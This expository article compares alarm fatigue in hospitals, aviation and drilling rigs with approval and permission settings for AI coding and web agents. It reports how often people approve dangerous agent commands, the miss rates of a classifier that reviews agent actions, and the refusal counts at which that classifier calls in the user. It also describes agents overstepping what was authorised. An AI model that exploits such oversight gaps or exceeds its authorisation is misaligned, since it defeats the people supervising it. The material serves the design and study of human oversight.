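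Checking trends at set times instead of using alarms suits work that can wait a few hours. *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms* reports a study of this approach with 56 patients on a surgical ward. Wearable sensors measured heart and breathing rates every minute without sounding alarms. Nurses looked at the trends six times a day and doctors looked once. Staff recognised all 17 worrying trends in time. With so few cases, this could be partly luck, since staff who miss one trend in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of catching all 17. The nurses' checks were also about four hours apart, so the ward would need another way to detect a sudden collapse.

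## Approval and check-in settings in AI agents

An AI agent can stop and wait for its supervisor, unlike a patient, whose condition changes whether or not a nurse is looking. Each stop is a chance to prevent harm but takes up the supervisor's time. In the studies so far, people have approved many requests they should have refused. More informative prompts have helped them refuse harmful actions, but letting them write their own rules in advance has not.

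### Four ways to supervise an agent

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent reads files, edits some of them, runs commands and perhaps downloads something. An agent that acts on websites might read emails, book a trip and pay for it. The person in charge can supervise either agent in four ways, and many people combine them.

| Arrangement | When the person reviews | What the person can miss |
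|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before every action of certain types | A harmful action that looks routine |
| Approve a plan | Once, before the work starts | An action that the plan left out |
| Let it run and interrupt | Whenever the person looks | An action that finishes first |
| Have it ask when unsure | When the agent detects a problem or a choice | A mistake the agent makes confidently |

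An agent's approval setting largely determines how often a person reviews its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Approving every action would take about ten reviews per instruction, while approving a plan might take one.

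An agent's approval settings set a threshold for review, like an alert threshold. The threshold is low if every command needs approval and high if only deletions do. If the agent asks when it is unsure, the threshold depends largely on its training, so the user can't adjust it as precisely.

Claude Code lets users choose a permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, reports that new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode by default since 14 August 2026. If users of agents change defaults as rarely as the Helsinki theatre staff did, Anthropic's choice of default will affect oversight more than most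 users' own choices.

### Why automatic approval and interruptions can both rise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, when manual approval was still the default in Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

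Automatic approval and interruptions can both rise because refusing an action and interrupting the agent are two ways to correct it. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt to correct the agent before it finishes. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be better at noticing when to step in, or may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. The averages don't show whether the people who approved automatically were the ones who interrupted.

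Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An AI model assigned these reasons, and the researchers could not check its work because privacy rules prevented them from reading the sessions.

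The data therefore can't show whether people intervened at the right moments, because that would require an independent judgement of the actions, including those nobody stopped. More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

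The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% wanted the agent to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their ratings of how much freedom to give the agent, while differences between types of work explained 2%. As with levels of automation, people seem to use a preferred setting for most tasks.

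### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. The post describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval fatigue resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals.

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of plans. It concludes that many users click through the approval prompts without reviewing each command.

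The percentages alone don't prove this. If only one action in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of actions. A plan also covers many actions, so it gives the user more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each action, they would object to something in 39% of plans with about 16 actions. They may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

Surveys give better evidence that people don't read every prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

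In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Checking the code can't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

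The most direct evidence comes from an Anthropic trial, summarised by two other companies, in which paid testers were shown commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) gives 1,053 as the number of testers, so each may have faced one dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the exact rates might not apply to ordinary use.

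People did much better in a browser game where about 34% of commands were threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 409,000 decisions players made under time pressure. Some of their success came from blocking too many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players also knew to expect threats, which developers have little reason to do on an ordinary day.

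### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more prompts can produce worse oversight because a reviewer has limited attention. It compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second gives the reviewer more chances to stop a harmful action, but by the three-hundredth routine request they may be clicking without reading.

The figures from Anthropic's trial give a rough idea of how much reducing prompts might help. Suppose an agent produces 300 prompts, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5% after that. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the user catches 7% overall. Now suppose a filter reduces the prompts to 30 and keeps 90% of the dangerous actions among them. The user then catches about 15%, about twice as many as before, but 85% still go ahead. The testers missed five out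 of six dangerous commands early in the session, so fatigue can't be their main problem.

Auto mode reduces prompts by sorting actions into tiers by their likely consequences. The agent can read files and search without review. It can also edit project files without review, because the developer can inspect and undo those changes later. A classifier reviews most other actions, such as running commands or changing files outside the project.

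Anthropic's tests show the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. The classifier has a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in real use by the company's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

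Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about 8 in 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. Each refusal goes to the agent, which looks for a safer method, so the user is spared the tedium of answering every one. The system calls the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for blocking an action and a much higher one for interrupting the user.

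These tests measured the classifier and did not examine whether people pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some evidence on that. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

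One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions, leaving people to judge ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 54% of those seven, compared with 60% in the group that judged everything, so fewer prompts did not visibly improve judgement. But people in both groups spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter.

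### Letting users write the rules

Yan's third group set their own thresholds before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This is the closest test so far of letting ordinary users control when an agent asks for approval.

| | Approve every action | AI model filters | User writes rules |
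|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked significantly fewer unrequested actions than those who approved every action. The difference between the rule writers and the filtered group was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

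The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. The "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 unrequested actions.

It is less clear why this group approved so much. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already taken precautions. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later. People also sometimes welcome actions they didn't request. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and nearly everyone who saw that request approved it. Excluding that request, rule-writers still approved 61% of the requests they saw, compared with 32% in the group that judged every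 action.

Some tools learn rules from what a user has approved. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may be tired. A system that learned from tired users would ask them less and less about the actions they had stopped checking.

### Making each prompt more informative

Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they don't show how often either problem causes it.

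Sometimes the information a user needs to judge an approval request is in an earlier step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts for such cases with 80 volunteers. Each person judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but combined their effect into one statement, for example, that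 the attachment came from individual invoices and would go to the auditor.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Statement of combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from better judgement, although people also became slightly more inclined to refuse everything. By the usual signal-detection formula, d′, which measures how well people told harmful actions from harmless ones, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the statement. Most of the reduction in harmful approvals came from adding facts. Any further benefit of the statement over the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 8 percentage points in the statement's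 favour, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

In the vehicle experiments, fuller displays did less to help people catch mistakes, perhaps because they showed only the program's reasoning. Hossain and colleagues' prompts used an independent record of the agent's actions and repeated the user's words, so people had something to check the request against.

The statement can still mislead if the monitoring program behind it misses a violation. In a separate test, the program detected 89% of them. The volunteers always saw correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Also, half the requests were harmful, a far higher share than most users would meet.

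At 33 seconds each, 100 informative prompts would take 55 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. Few people would keep that up every day, so a designer who wants users to read informative prompts probably has to reserve them for actions with serious consequences. None of these studies tested this approach over weeks of real work.

### Plans, checkpoints and planted tests

Reviewing a plan involves the kind of decision that users already tend to make. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with them, but it doesn't show that users catch dangerous steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent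 would do. Reviewing a plan protects the user only if the agent stops when it departs from that plan.

Checkpoints during a task are a compromise between reviewing the plan and reviewing every action. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues scheduled checkpoints using a model similar to the interval models for looking at instruments. The 48 participants preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, but this preference doesn't show that checkpoints help people catch mistakes.

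Planted test cases could show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. The system would occasionally present a harmful request that can't take effect, record the reviewer's answer and tell them if they missed it. This would give feedback that supervisors rarely get in ordinary work, and might make reviewers expect real threats. But it would also add prompts, and reviewers might learn to recognise the fake ones. The browser game and Anthropic's trial used dangerous commands to measure attention, but neither tested whether regular planted cases improve it.

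Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make people think, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating reviewers before their attention fades. They based these proposals on earlier research into automation and attention, and did not test them with people supervising agents. Rotation would be the simplest to test with Anthropic's method. A fresh reviewer would take over after 50 prompts, and researchers would measure whether the share of dangerous commands blocked rises from 5% back to 17%.

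## Accident investigations and the rules on changing alerts

Experiments rarely last long enough for a bad alert setting to cause a disaster, but in three well-documented cases accident investigators found that an alert had been narrowed, inhibited or silenced before the accident. In all three, other warnings still worked but people did not act on them in time, so it is hard to tell how much difference the missing alert would have made. Standards for process plants and medical equipment limit such changes to alerts. The European Union's rule on human oversight of AI will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it does not deal with settings directly.

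### The altitude warning at Guam

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), explains why a ground system meant to prevent such crashes gave no useful warning.

The system, called the minimum safe altitude warning, ran on the radar computers used by the controllers who guide aircraft towards the airport. It alerted a controller when an aircraft was too low for the terrain or soon would be. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, installed it at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers thought it gave too many false alerts, so the Guam facility requested a change and the FAA's regional office approved it. From February 1995,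 the software suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar, leaving only a ring one nautical mile wide, about 4% of the original area.

FAA representatives described the change as a temporary solution, but it was still in place two and a half years later. An FAA order allowed facilities to inhibit the warning temporarily and asked them to submit a brief written report. When the NTSB requested documents explaining the change at Guam, the FAA could not give the specific reasons. FAA evaluators had noticed the restriction in July 1995 but recorded it as an "informational" item that needed no action. The next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

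The FAA already knew that this kind of setting could be dangerous. In 1989, an airliner approaching Kansas City hit transmission cables in an area where the software suppressed alerts, and the NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA changed its guidance, and the NTSB closed the matter in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

A simulation after the crash showed that the original settings would have produced a visible and audible alert 64 seconds before impact. The pilots had switched to the airport tower's frequency, so the approach controller would have had to call the tower, and the tower would have had to call the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for both calls and for the pilots to avoid the hill.

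That conclusion depends on a prompt response from people who did not respond promptly to other warnings. The approach controller had a second radar display with its own visual alert, which came on six seconds before the crash and stayed on for at least 23 seconds afterwards, but he was not monitoring the flight. In the cockpit, an automatic voice called out the falling height. The aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the pilots had begun to climb at the call 12 seconds before impact. The first officer called for the landing to be abandoned six seconds later, and the captain began to do so about two seconds after that. Still, an audible alarm in the control room would have come much earlier, and it might have caught the controller's attention when the visual alert did not.

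The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause. It listed the intentional inhibition of the warning and the FAA's failure to manage the system as contributing factors. The FAA's own summary, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns" and omits the word "intentional" when it reports the NTSB's finding.

The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

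### Gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 people died. The US Coast Guard (2011) found that the rig's gas detectors reported to a panel on the bridge. The chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the crew routinely left some detectors "inhibited". If one of these detected gas, the panel would show it but no alarm would sound. The crew did this to stop false alarms from waking people at night.

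Accounts differ about what the crew had inhibited. Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010) describes it as the general alarm, which warns everyone on board. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports testimony that the alarm system had been inhibited for a year. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that Williams also said supervisors, when told about it, replied that they had orders to keep it that way.

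The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed this. The company says in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* that a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm, that this arrangement was neither an oversight nor a convenience, and that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, which found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced. The Coast Guard did not fully settle the question. It stated in its summary that some gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions, but in its formal conclusions only that some "may have been".

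Many gas alarms did work. gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* lists official findings, including that 20 alarms for the highest level of gas went off on the bridge. The crew was supposed to sound the general alarm once two detectors had activated, but nobody did. Nobody on the bridge shut down the engines either, although they could ignite gas. The officer on watch had not been trained in when to do this and knew of no procedure that required it. The decision was also difficult because the engines powered the system that held the rig over the well.

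The Coast Guard thought an immediate engine shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. It listed the bypassed alarms among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit, but did not link any particular death to an inhibited detector. An automatic general alarm might have given people very little time, because the Coast Guard put both the first gas alarms and the first explosion at about 9.50 pm.

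There is less dispute that the crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves that can seal the well, stood in the driller's cabin. Air pressure kept gas out of the panel, and the power was supposed to cut off if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors could trigger the shutdown, so the crew left it bypassed. A crew member had told the chief electrician that it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". With the shutdown bypassed, gas that entered the panel could reach live electrical parts, which the Coast Guard considered one of several possible sources of ignition.

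### A heart monitor at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital while connected to a heart monitor. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) describes the hospital's own investigation. The patient was recovering from abdominal surgery and was due to have a pacemaker fitted the next day. He had seen his family less than an hour before staff found him without a pulse.

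For abnormal heart rhythms, the monitors gave three loud, high beeps if the rhythm was life-threatening, two lower beeps for a less urgent warning, and a single tone for an advisory. Engineers found that the alarms for life-threatening rhythms were off at the central station and that the bedside monitor's volume was also off. Both had worked when the patient arrived two days earlier. The hospital never established who had changed them or when.

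It therefore could not establish the reason either. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient's death brings focus to recurring problems with critical alarms* reports the chief nurse's suggestion that someone might have turned the monitor off during another patient's crisis, believing that they had only paused the alarm. Staff did not know that they could turn off the alarms for life-threatening rhythms. The monitors were eight months old, and nurses assumed that they would always sound in an emergency. A message on both the central and bedside screens showed that the rhythm alarms were off, but nobody recognised it.

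The three-beep alarm should have sounded when the patient's heart rhythm became life-threatening, but it had been turned off. The two-beep warning did sound, first for low oxygen and then, for a long time, for a slow heart rate. According to the Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing messages on three hallway signs over about 20 minutes. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Nurses might have noticed the louder three-beep alarm, but turning it back on would not have addressed why they missed the quieter one.

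The hospital disabled the "off" option on all its monitors and set a minimum volume of 10%, with 50% as the default. It assigned nurses to watch the central screens. It also ran a campaign with the slogan "Every Alarm Warrants Action" and changed some default settings to reduce needless alarms. Reducing needless alarms is more promising than the campaign. An alarm-management guide from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, argues that ignoring a system with many false alarms is rational, and that neither training nor discipline will stop people doing it.

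### What these cases can establish

The three investigations show that silencing an alert for an understandable reason can become dangerous when the change outlasts that reason and the people who depend on the alert don't know it has been silenced. A detailed report can also show that a safeguard was missing, such as a rule for ending a temporary change.

Accident reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often changing an alert does harm. At the rate recorded after the crash, the Guam restriction would have spared controllers about 16,000 nuisance alarms between February 1995 and August 1997. Investigators had no way to count how often having fewer alarms helped someone notice a different problem.

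Audits of many sites can at least show how common bad settings are. After the crash, the FAA reviewed ten towers and found that staff at three facilities had entered warning altitudes as heights above the ground, when the software expected heights above sea level. As a result, the warning altitudes at two of the three were hundreds of feet too low. Staff did not make these errors because they wanted fewer alarms, so a ban on inhibiting alerts would not have prevented them.

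### Which rules apply at the end of 2026

Different kinds of rule cover process plants, medical equipment, aircraft and AI systems, and only some of them are law.

ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, are closely related standards for alarms in process plants. AIChE's guide uses the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, and the second edition of IEC 62682 dates from 2022. IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for alarms on medical equipment, was first published in 2003. Its second edition dates from 2006 and was amended in 2012 and 2020. Such standards are binding only where a law, regulator or contract adopts them.

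The first step under the process standards is to reduce the number of alarms. In a procedure called rationalisation, a plant reviews each alarm and records its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. Designers can then suppress alarms that carry no information, such as a low-flow alarm on a unit that has already shut down. AIChE's guide estimates that automatically suppressing low-priority alarms for a set time during a major upset removes about 80% of alarms, if the plant has prioritised its alarms correctly.

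Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it until the system automatically brings it back. Permanently changing an alarm's limit goes through the plant's procedure for approving changes. The medical standard similarly distinguishes pausing an alarm, which ends by itself, from turning it off, which lasts until someone turns it back on. If the chief nurse's suggestion was right, somebody at Massachusetts General confused pausing an alarm with turning it off.

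In Europe, the main guidance on AI in aviation is a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Its second issue, published in 2024, is not binding and covers explanations more than alerts. Under its guidance, designers should decide how much detail an explanation needs and when the user should see it, and users should be able to ask for more detail.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. These human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

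Article 14 is not yet binding on these systems. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

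The table compares the rules on four points.

| | Who may change a setting | Within what limits | Record and visibility | When it reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants (ISA-18.2, IEC 62682) | Operators can shelve alarms; permanent changes need approval | The plant decides which alarms operators can shelve, and for how long | The plant records approved settings, and operators can list shelved alarms | Shelving ends automatically; approved changes stay |
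| Medical equipment (IEC 60601-1-8) | Staff can pause alarms; the hospital controls stored defaults | The hospital controls whether staff can turn off all alarms indefinitely | The equipment shows that an alarm is paused or off | A pause ends automatically; "off" does not |
| European aviation guidance on AI | Users can request more explanation | The designer sets the options | The system records data that can explain its behaviour afterwards | No general rule |
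| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system can override or stop it | Measures must suit the risk | Article 12 requires automatic event logs but does not specifically mention changes to alerts | No rule |

An AI system could therefore meet Article 14's requirement that users can override every output and still leave an alert silenced for years. A company that wants to prevent this will have to write its own rule or adopt one from the process industry.

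### What would have helped

At Guam, the facility requested the change and a regional office approved it, so requiring approval would not have prevented the problem. Approval also works poorly if staff don't know who can give it. In the FAA's review after the crash, air traffic staff gave different answers about who had the authority to adjust the warning.

People can still miss a change that is displayed. The hospital's monitors showed that the alarms were off. On the Deepwater Horizon, an audit seven months before the explosion found that the fire and gas panel in the driller's cabin showed faults and an override that made the system inoperable, and that the two drillers on duty did not know. People are more likely to notice a silenced alert if they routinely check for one, such as at shift handover.

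They should also test whether the alert reaches the right person. In September 1999, an FAA representative said that Guam's tower was receiving audible altitude alerts. The next month, the FAA confirmed that it wasn't. The tower had the equipment, but the alarm sounded there only if the approach facility transferred responsibility for an aircraft's data to the tower, which it never did. The FAA corrected this on 24 October, more than two years after the crash.

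Automatic reversion could have made more difference at Guam, depending on the interval. If the restriction had expired every eight hours, staff would have had to renew it about 2,700 times before the crash and would probably have stopped thinking about it, as users do with approval prompts. A monthly expiry would have required about 30 renewals, and each would have been a chance to ask whether a smaller inhibited area would do, especially if the software had kept a list of the alerts it was suppressing and someone had checked which of them were real.
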